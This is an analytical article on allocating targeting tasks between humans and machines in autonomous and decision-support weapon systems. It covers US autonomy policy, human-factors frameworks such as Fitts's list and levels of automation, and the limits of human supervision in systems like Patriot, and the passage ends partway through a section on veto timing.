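# Dividing tasks between people and machines in autonomous systems, and the competence needed to approve probabilistic targeting

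## The decisions between a sensor and a strike, and who takes them

Task allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does, which a machine does, and which they share. Engineers do this when they design a cockpit or a car that steers itself, and armed forces do it when they bring computers into targeting, which is deciding what to attack, with what, and when. Much of the software used in targeting consists of decision support systems, which gather and analyse data and recommend options for a person to accept or reject. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) names the Maven Smart System as the best-known American example and lists Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender among the foreign ones.

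Such software often displays a probability. A model assigns a confidence score to an object in an image, say 0.87 for "missile launcher", and a person has to turn that score into a yes-or-no decision about a strike. It is unclear whether the person with the authority to do that can judge how reliable the score is. The model may not be right as often as its scores suggest, may not have been trained on images of similar terrain, and may give the same score to many farm lorries.

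A radiologist has a similar problem when software marks a patch on a chest scan as probably cancerous. She has to decide whether to send the patient for a biopsy based on a probability from a model she did not build, and she can go wrong by trusting the mark or by dismissing it. But she can usually order another test, and a laboratory will often settle whether the patch was a tumour. An officer approving a strike may have only minutes to decide, an enemy who is trying to fool the sensor, and no comparable way to confirm what the target was.

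### One target, from detection to assessment

In an imaginary case, a vehicle under a net at the edge of a village may be a mobile missile launcher. "Kill chain" is the military term for the path from first sight of a target to the strike. Different forces divide it into different stages, and this section uses seven: detect, identify, nominate, choose a weapon, approve, strike, assess.

Detection begins when a drone or satellite passes over the village. An analyst can watch only so many pictures, while software can search every feed at once. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Detection is the least disputed job to give a machine, but people may never look at what the software doesn't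 flag.

To identify the vehicle, software compares its shape with examples in its training data and proposes a label. An analyst checks the label against other evidence, such as intercepted radio traffic or the vehicle's route. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on unpublished American targeting doctrine, the doctrine's drafters also expect AI to corroborate data by quickly comparing it across several sensors. Some targeting experts would like automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review.

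Nomination means proposing the vehicle for attack. A decision support system for an artillery staff can report likely threats, rank them and suggest which friendly units are best placed to engage, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. A staff officer still has to decide whether the launcher belongs on the list, which depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.

Next, someone matches a weapon to the target, which American planners call weaponeering, and assigns an aircraft or a battery to deliver it. Software can estimate the blast and compare the options, while planners decide how much risk to nearby houses to propose. The American cycle for planning air sorties takes 72 hours of lead time, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that decision support could shorten it considerably. They also expect software to write and send the formatted orders once someone has decided.

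Even if the vehicle is correctly labelled as a launcher, the law of armed conflict requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A score of 0.87 for "launcher" doesn't measure the risk to people in the house next door. Software can estimate how many people are nearby, but the approver has to weigh that estimate against the military value of the strike.

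Who approves a strike depends on how much warning there was. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, contrasts two cases in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In the first, planners have studied a fixed target for days or weeks. A team picks the target, a senior official authorises it after consulting lawyers, and the pilot does little more than confirm the release. In May 1999 an American aircraft on this kind of mission hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, but these were wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers failed to catch the error.

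When a target appears suddenly, the same few people may have to identify it, approve a strike and carry it out within moments. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know. Technology and Society notes that one investigation counted 130 human errors. Any comparison between people and machines should take such errors into account, because the machine has to do better than people actually do.

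A pilot may have to press a button to carry out the strike, or the weapon may time its own shot and steer itself to the target. Some weapons have a camera in the nose, and a person watching its feed can still change the aim point or divert the weapon, but must do so in a very short time and under great stress.

In the assessment after the strike, software can compare before-and-after images to measure the damage. People have to establish whether the vehicle was a launcher and whether anyone else was hurt, then decide whether to strike again. The assessment also produces evidence for checking the 0.87 score, but later approvers can learn from it only if someone records whether the vehicle was a launcher.

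A machine can take part in all these steps without making the weapon autonomous under American policy. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, lets a "semi-autonomous" weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, prioritize selected targets, decide when to fire and home in. But an operator must keep control over which individual targets, or which specific group of targets, the weapon engages.

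### Automation, autonomy and advice

In Technology and Society, Cummings proposes distinguishing automated from autonomous systems by how they handle uncertainty. An automated system follows clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data, while an autonomous one interprets data about an unstructured world, generates alternatives and chooses among them without being certain. Most real systems lie in between. Her example is the US Air Force's Global Hawk surveillance drone, which is highly automated and uses a low level of autonomy only when it loses its link and has to land itself.

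The Department of Defense instead defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them without needing anything more from an operator. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is, so an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew makes every targeting decision. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* classes it as arguably autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. But it might count as merely automated by Cummings's test, because homing on a radar signal looks closer to rule-following than to reasoning.

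A decision support system, by contrast, may run the most advanced AI in the headquarters without firing any weapon itself. The two technologies also differ in what their users may not know. A News explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Someone who approves a recommendation from a decision support system knows exactly which target will be hit, but may have little idea why the software proposed it.

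David Deptula, a retired air force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The distinction is sound, but which side a system falls on depends on what the approver does. If an officer accepts every recommendation after a glance, the software effectively controls the outcome. The American directive also covers only weapon systems, while Just Security warns that the war in Iran has already shown AI automating or advising on steps before and after anyone aims and fires. A program that only compiles the target list could therefore shape thousands of attacks without fitting any of the directive's three classes.

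### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's place in the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to those the Pentagon calls operator-supervised. Weapons in neither class are commonly called "out of the loop". The Pentagon does not use these phrases to define its classes.

| Position | What the person does | Nearest Pentagon class | Example |
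|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Chooses the target or the specific group of targets before the weapon engages | Semi-autonomous | A homing missile that a gunner fires at a chosen tank |
| On the loop | Watches while the system selects and engages, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Patriot or Aegis air defences in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Autonomous, without supervision | Russia's V2U drone, as reports describe it |

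A person in the loop does not necessarily control the weapon all the way to impact. The gunner in the first row is in the loop because they choose the target before launch, though they may have no way to call the missile back. Air defence crews are on the loop because of speed. According to Technology and Society, even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and incoming rockets may not allow that much time.

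Cummings wrote in 2019 that no force was using offensive autonomous weapons on a changing battlefield. This is probably no longer true. According to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025. The drone can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. Such claims are hard to check from outside. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

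Which row a weapon belongs in depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security reasonably concludes that autonomy is partly a choice about how to use a machine. A commander could therefore move the same drone to another row by changing an order.

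What counts as selecting a target can also be unclear. Under Department of Defense definitions, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a whole type of tank is too broad. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the department's directive does not make clear whether the operator or the drones selected those tanks.

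The official wording on human control is changing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV reports that the doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop initiating actions, and future systems as ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but that statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The directive's existing standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser than the meaningful human control that campaigners want.

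### Four people and what each has to know

Debates about "the human" in these systems often treat several people who work years and miles apart as if they were one person. The competence of at least four of them can affect what happens to the vehicle under the net.

The designer chooses the data from which the model learns, sets the score at which the software raises an alert, and lays out the screen. These choices require knowing where the model fails and how a tired person will read a display at night. The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.

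The operator works with the system and sees its output first. Operators need much less statistics but much more familiarity with the system. They need to know what state it is in, what it does when they switch a function on, how to switch it off, and what it looks like when it starts to go wrong.

The commander who approves the attack may never touch the software. This person receives a recommendation, perhaps with a score or perhaps with the score reduced to "high confidence". The commander has to know the law, the mission, the civilian surroundings and how much weight the recommendation deserves as evidence. This is the least technical of the four jobs, but it carries the heaviest responsibility. NDTV reports that under the 2026 doctrine, commanders answer for adherence to the law of war whatever automated tool they use. Yet the Department of Defense asks the armed services to certify only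 that operators have been trained. For commanders, it asks the services to maintain training and doctrine that ensure they understand a system's capabilities and limits, but doesn't ask for certification.

The official who approves fielding, the release of a system for operational use, decides about a machine rather than a target. That official needs to know how often the system erred in testing, under what conditions, and how closely those conditions resemble the places where troops will use it. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that testing was realistic, that the legal review is complete and that there is a regime for monitoring changes in the operating environment. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks skip this senior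 review, though the Department of Defense still requires rigorous testing of semi-autonomous weapons. Keeping a person in the loop therefore lowers the level of scrutiny a machine receives before fielding, on the assumption that the person will supply the judgment later.

Information does not always pass from one of these people to the next. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were building ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at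 an early stage, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole Pentagon. If no one monitors a system, a commander who reads its score two years after fielding is relying on tests from conditions that may no longer hold, and cannot tell this from the screen.

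## Frameworks for dividing tasks between people and machines

A system's designer decides which parts of the job the software will do long before a commander sees a score. Engineers have had written frameworks for that decision since 1951, many of them from aviation. Some frameworks compare the abilities of people and machines, while others start from who has the authority to act or how uncertain the situation is. The choice of framework matters because a task assigned to a person under one can be assigned to a machine under another.

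### Fitts's list

A 1951 US National Research Council report on designing a national air traffic control system, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed eleven abilities in which either people or the machines of the day were better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the original wording.

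A designer who takes Fitts's list literally breaks a job into functions and gives each one to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. For example, the autopilot holds an aircraft on a set heading, and the pilot decides whether to divert around a storm. Engineers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review which found that practitioners still used the list or a variant of it more than any other technique.

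They defend Fitts's list as a theory of what engineers have already automated. It fits that history rather well, since machines have mostly taken over the fast, forceful and routine work. It is less useful for deciding how to use a new machine. Fitts's group compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. In 1962 Fitts also pointed out a problem with any such comparison. Once psychologists understand how a person does something, engineers should in principle be able to program a computer to do it as well or better. The human side of the list would then contain only the abilities that nobody has yet explained. By then he considered the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

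Outside the list, the 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. It also warned that a pilot who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand. The list can't account for either concern because it compares abilities at a single moment, and skills change with practice.

### Ten levels of automation

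Under Fitts's list, a function belongs to one side or the other. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation on which the two can share a decision. Cummings (2014) reproduced the ten-level version in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
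| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

Designers can use the scale to describe precisely who has authority. At level 5 the machine acts only after the person approves, so it waits if an officer is distracted. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time, so the same distraction lets it go ahead. The terms "in the loop" (roughly level 5 and below) and "on the loop" (roughly levels 6 and 7) do not specify what happens if the officer does nothing.

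Designers cannot determine from the scale alone which level to choose. The scale also mainly covers the decision and leaves out how the person got the information behind it. Suppose two systems each propose one target and wait for approval. In one, the officer has watched all the drone video, and in the other, the officer has watched only the few seconds that software selected. Both systems are at level 5, but the second officer is much less likely to notice a mistake.

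### Four stages, each with its own level

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. The designer sets the level of automation separately for each stage. In a hospital, a monitor can alert staff to abnormal symptoms, software can diagnose the illness and recommend a treatment, and a pump can deliver the drug. The hospital could fully automate the diagnosis and still have a doctor choose the treatment.

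The designer then checks how the proposed settings are likely to affect people. Parasuraman and colleagues start with four effects: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the parts fit together. These criteria help the designer choose a level of automation, but they are not a formula. If a wrong action could kill someone, for example, there is a case for automating the analysis more heavily than the decision.

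Cook and Smallman (2013) applied an extension of the model to drones and other unmanned vehicles in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*. They interviewed 27 experts in stages. Thirteen of them, all from a commercial drone company, described how people and automation divided each task at the time and the division they expected in future. For some detection tasks, the researchers then worked out what information the person and the automation would have to exchange. They concluded that existing displays did not meet even current operators' needs. The allocations were the expectations of experienced people, and nobody had yet tested whether they would work.

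### What more automation does to performance

In 2014 Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments to find out what people gain and lose as automation increases. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage or automated a later stage. For each experiment they ranked the systems from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to compare that order with the order of the results. A tau of +1 means the two orders match exactly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

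| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually improved performance while it worked, but tended to worsen performance when it broke down and people had to do the job by hand. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many extra errors a given level of automation would cause.

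Some earlier researchers had recommended medium levels of automation as the best compromise. Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks, but the drawbacks seemed to increase most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, the scores for the individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown. The recommendation to keep people involved in choosing actions is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the −0.90 suggests.

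These results are also hard to apply to targeting, because "breakdown" in this analysis meant that the automation stopped and the operator had to resume the task. Targeting software is more likely to keep running and make a mistake, such as labelling a farm lorry as a launcher. Onnasch and colleagues treated errors in which people followed wrong advice as a measure of situation awareness, for which the trend was weaker and results were mixed across experiments. Most participants were students, although the trade-off looked much the same in the few experiments with professionals.

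Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces. Replying to Kaber, who had run several of the experiments and criticised the levels approach, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that designers cannot deduce from experiments. They would rather derive design principles from research on complex work itself. Wickens (2017), a co-author of both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis, defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The direction of the trade-off is probably still a useful warning early in design, but it can't replace a trial of the actual system with the people who will use it.

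### Whether to divide tasks at all

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected this way of dividing tasks because it assumes that a machine can replace a piece of human work and leave the rest unchanged. They argued that automation transforms the work, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They wanted developers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together" rather than who does what.

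Giving one task to a machine can change the tasks left to the person. An analyst who used to watch drone video for vehicles, and now checks the vehicles that software finds, sees less of the ordinary traffic that makes an unusual vehicle stand out. The analyst also has to learn what sort of mistakes the software makes. Bainbridge (1983) made a related point about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the difficulty to Fitts's generation, which used training, design and automation partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines around them.

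De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of teamwork between people and machines offer broad insight but do not explicitly answer whether to automate a given function. Because these theories make few definite predictions, they are hard to prove wrong. They cite Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon the question of which tasks people should do and which machines should do. They add that Fitts's own report predicted that automation would change the nature of human work.

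Both sides have a point, and their positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Two years before Dekker and Woods published their objection, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Someone still has to decide whether a program displays a recommendation or acts on it. Dekker and Woods's objection implies that this decision can only be provisional. Once the system is in use, the designer has to examine the job the person now has and revise the division of tasks if that job has become impossible to do well.

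In 2012, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, criticized the levels on more practical grounds. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. The studies focused on the computer rather than its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, whereas a drone may hold its own course while a person points its camera. The board wanted the Pentagon to drop levels and examine three things about each design: which people it supports, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes between phases of the mission; and what the designer gives up for each gain. For instance, software that computes the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with a surprise.

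This criticism only partly applies to the four-stage model, because it allows one system to have several levels at once. But a designer would still have to set the levels again for each phase of a mission. Cummings defends the ten levels on the grounds that nobody intended them as rigid design criteria and that they gave engineers a language for comparing designs.

### Allocation that shifts, and tasks that people and machines share

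A system can reassign tasks during a mission if the best division of work changes. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers fixing its type and level in advance. With adaptive allocation, the machine might take over some tasks when the operator's workload rises and hand them back when it falls. This requires a good estimate of workload. De Winter and Dodou describe a system that spaced out messages to car drivers according to their workload, estimated from their age, speed and the curve of the road. They question whether such calculations would hold outside the laboratory. If the estimate is wrong, the system could give more work to someone who is already struggling.

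Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, propose shifting tasks according to trust. The people and robots in a team score one another on whether they can do a job, how likely they are to succeed, and whether they stick to the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits. If the most capable member has a low score, the job may go to the next most suitable one. The researchers tried this in a simulation in which four software agents explored a maze, and the trust scores rose and fell during the mission. No people took part, so the simulation did not test whether soldiers and robots would score each other accurately.

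Baber and colleagues also use coactive design, a 2014 method based on interdependence, the ways in which team members rely on one another. For every function, the designer grades each member twice. The first grade records whether the member can perform the function without help, can perform it but not with complete reliability, can perform only parts of it, or cannot perform it. The second records whether the member's support for someone else performing it makes the work more efficient, makes it more reliable, is indispensable, or is of no use. In effect, the grades show where two members will have to communicate.

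Grading members by what they can do resembles Fitts's list, as Baber and colleagues acknowledge. But a designer who also grades support can find a good use for a machine that is unreliable by itself, or for a person who can't do the job alone. The maze also showed that communication needs careful design. A red square was a token for one agent to collect and a trap for others, so an agent reporting one had to explain what the square meant. A targeting team has a similar problem if its software marks a vehicle "hostile" because it resembles enemy equipment, but the commander takes "hostile" to mean that the rules allow an attack.

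### Reasoning and uncertainty

In her 2014 article, Cummings proposed a scheme that takes account of uncertainty. She added expertise as a fourth kind to the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. In her scheme, uncertainty is lowest for skills and rises through rules and knowledge to expertise. Computers have the advantage when uncertainty is low and people when it is high, with no sharp boundaries in between.

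Skill-based behaviour is a trained, nearly automatic response to an error that someone can see. A pilot notices that the aircraft is below its set altitude and pulls up with little thought. Machines are good at this if their sensors are reliable, and they don't get tired, whereas people struggle to hold their attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Cummings cites mining trucks that drive themselves day and night. They follow their routes so exactly that programmers have to add variation to stop them wearing ruts.

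Rule-based behaviour means following a procedure. When an engine warning light comes on, the pilot finds the right page of the manual and works through the steps. A computer will carry out the steps more consistently than a person, but a person or machine must first choose the right procedure, and one alarm can signal several faults. Route planning is similar. Software finds the quickest route under the conditions it has been given, but it may have no data on an accident that has just blocked the road. Cummings considers this kind of task well suited to collaboration between people and machines, partly because a decent plan in time is often better than an optimal plan based on wrong assumptions.

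In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure settles what to do, so a person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. In January 2009, a US Airways captain who had lost thrust over New York chose to ditch in the Hudson River rather than try for an airport. The Airbus's flight control system helped by trimming the aircraft and computing the ideal glide speed, so even this decision depended on both the pilot and the machine.

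For Cummings, expertise comes from using knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours. Experts can assess a situation quickly without comparing every possible plan.

Her advice to designers follows from the diagram. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, provided the sensors are reliable. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if engineers have established and tested the rules. For knowledge-based tasks, machines can help organise and filter information. She thought human reasoning was superior for tasks that need expertise, with the machine as a teammate. Uncertainty can matter more than the type of task. Steering a car is a skill, but a driverless car that cannot reliably detect a traffic officer's gestures still needs a person. The uncertainty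 may come from outside the system, such as from weather or an enemy's movements, or from inside it, such as from a failing sensor, an erratic operator or the software's own algorithms.

As evidence for collaboration, she cites an experiment in which one person supervised several robots on a search task. Results were up to 50 percent better when the person could coach the automation than when it worked alone. She restated the scheme for autonomous systems in *Informing Autonomous System Design* (2018).

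### The scheme in 2026

Some of the judgments in the 2014 article are now out of date. Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially true expertise, was still beyond computers and that progress was slow. As of 2026, general-purpose AI models can prove new theorems, write and debug large programs, and work through problems without being given rules for them. She called learning from unlabelled images immature and cited a system with 15.8 percent accuracy, but the most capable models now begin their training largely on unlabelled data. Computer vision has also improved enough for driverless taxis to carry passengers in several cities, though not everywhere or in all weather.

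Her warning about brittleness has held up better. In 2014 she was describing programs that could use only the variables their designers had thought of. A modern model learns patterns from its training data, but it can still fail when conditions differ from those in the data. Her point about sensors also holds, because better reasoning cannot recover a detail that the camera never recorded.

The uncertainty axis is still useful, but uncertainty has to be judged separately from the type of reasoning, although the diagram shows the two rising together. Proving a difficult theorem takes expert reasoning, yet the problem is fully stated and others can check the proof. Deciding whether a lorry belongs to the enemy may take much less reasoning, but the picture may be blurred, the driver may be trying to deceive, and nobody may ever confirm the answer. Cummings recognised part of this in 2014, when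 she described chess as arguably a low-uncertainty environment, particularly for computers. A designer in 2026 learns more about what to automate by asking how much is unknown, and whether anyone will find out if the answer was wrong, than by asking how advanced the reasoning has to be.

Her assumption that people do better as uncertainty rises is weaker. The F-15 pilots were there to exercise judgment, and they mistook the two Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. De Winter and Dodou also point to evidence that statistical prediction by computer can compete with human judgment. The axis also has no units, so a designer can't use it to tell where to stop assigning tasks to the machine. The scheme works well as a list of questions for a design team, but the team will need test results for both the people and the machine to answer them.

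### Two tasks compared

The table applies each approach to two tasks, landing an airliner on a properly equipped runway and identifying a moving vehicle as hostile. Both involve sensors, software and a person who may have to step in.

| Approach | Landing an airliner | Identifying a moving vehicle as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Fitts's list | The machine controls the aircraft and the pilot judges whether to land | In 1951, a job for a person; now the machine can take on much of the pattern recognition |
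| Ten levels | Level 5 if the crew must approve the automatic landing | Level 4 if the software only suggests a label |
| Four stages | High levels for sensing, analysis and control; a lower one for the decision to land | High for sensing, moderate for analysis, low for the decision |
| Substitution objection | Find out how pilots will keep their landing skills | Find out how analysts will learn what normal traffic looks like |
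| Defense Science Board | Divide the work separately for approach, touchdown and a missed landing | Divide it separately for operator and commander, and for a quiet patrol and an attack |
| Shifting allocation | The machine lands in fog and the pilot sometimes lands in clear weather | The machine does more when analysts have too much to check |
| Interdependence | The machine can land alone, and the pilot's monitoring adds reliability | The machine searches, and people supply evidence about who is in the vehicle |
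| Reasoning and uncertainty | Automate it, because it is a skill with reliable sensors | Keep a person in charge, because much is unknown |

The approaches largely agree that a machine can fly the landing. Cummings notes that military and commercial aircraft had been landing themselves for years, more precisely and smoothly than people. The approaches differ on what the pilot should do the rest of the time. A designer who went only by Fitts's list would automate every landing, but the findings of Onnasch and colleagues suggest that this could leave pilots less able to land when the equipment fails. Landing by hand in good weather is slightly less precise, but it gives pilots practice they may need for such a failure.

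The approaches differ on whether a person or a machine should identify a hostile vehicle, partly because this involves several tasks. Tracking a moving vehicle is close to a skill, and software can do it for many vehicles at once. Recognising the type of vehicle is pattern recognition, which Fitts assigned to people but a designer today might assign to a machine. Checking that no friendly unit is in the area mostly means following rules, if the records are up to date. Working out whether the people inside are fighters or are fleeing the fighting takes local knowledge, and the image may not contain the answer.

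If allocation shifts with analysts' workload, the software would take on more of the identification when its labels are least reliable and analysts have the least time to check them. Analysts are likely to be busiest during an attack, when smoke, damage and hurried movement may also make vehicles harder to recognise. A landing system that takes over in fog doesn't have this problem if its radio signals and other sensors work as well in fog as in clear weather.

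The four-stage model can also mislead a designer about the vehicle. In the model, labelling the vehicle is part of analysis, and the decision to attack comes later. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues reviewed seem to favour automating the analysis heavily and having a person choose the action. But if a unit's orders allow it to fire on any vehicle classed as hostile, the label may leave little for the officer who approves the strike to decide. A designer has to know those orders before setting the level of automation for analysis.

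Under Cummings's scheme, the person stays in charge of the identification because people can bring other knowledge to an uncertain case. This helps only if the analyst has more to go on than the blurred image the software used; otherwise the analyst is guessing from the same evidence. An analyst who can call a patrol near the village, or who knows that farmers there move their lorries at dusk, can correct the software.

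## Monitoring, vetoing and taking over from a machine

An analyst who knows that farmers move their lorries at dusk can correct targeting software only if she notices its mistake before anyone acts on it. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes when necessary. A missile crew does this when its battery fires automatically, and so does a driver whose car steers itself. People are bad at several parts of the job, although it looks easy because the machine does most of the work.

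### What supervision demands

A supervisor has to stay attentive while nothing happens, notice when something goes wrong, work out what is going on, and act in time. Researchers have measured all of these, mostly in laboratories and driving simulators.

Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) is the classic study of attention. Volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, and did no better after that. The double jumps came every few minutes, but a missile crew may wait weeks for an event that needs a response.

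A person who is already in control can react quickly. Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) estimated that drivers brake in about 0.7 seconds when they expect to, and in about 1.5 seconds when surprised.

Taking over from a machine is slower. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control of a car at 70 mph, with no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been doing something else. Drivers can also be holding the wheel before they have regained full control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

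Missile crews have different displays and training, so these figures give only a rough idea of their limits. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the same difficulties, drawing on Hawley's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the US Army's Patriot air defence system. Operators who have been out of the loop are slower to detect a fault and take longer to get back into the loop. Hawley reports that the general who asked for his help after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

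### Consent, veto and takeover

Designers commonly involve a person in one of three ways. In a consent design (level 5 of the ten-level scale), the machine waits for a person's approval before acting. In a veto design (level 6), the machine acts unless someone stops it. In a takeover design, the machine does the whole job until it meets something it can't handle, then alerts the person to take control.

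If a missile crew is distracted, a battery that needs their consent to fire may let an enemy missile through, and a battery that fires unless they veto it may shoot at a friendly aircraft. Which error is worse depends on what is in the sky. A design that relies on a person taking over needs something safe for the machine to do if nobody responds. A car can slow down and stop, but a battery with a warhead coming towards it has no equivalent safe action.

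In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only with an operator's consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the manufacturer's description of the system as automated with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". But a person who can only override the system is on the loop rather than in it, so the phrase overstates the operator's control in automatic mode.

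A person can veto a machine's action only if they have time to notice the alert, check it and press a button before the machine acts. According to course slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an officer has 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, its expected impact point and the target's identity. The timeline below uses that range and assumes 2 seconds to notice the alert and 1 second to stop the launch.

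| Event | Quickest check | Slowest check |
|---|---|---|
| The alert appears | 0 s | 0 s |
| The officer notices it | 2 s | 2 s |
| The officer finishes checking | 12 s | 62 s |
| The officer stops the launch | 13 s | 63 s |

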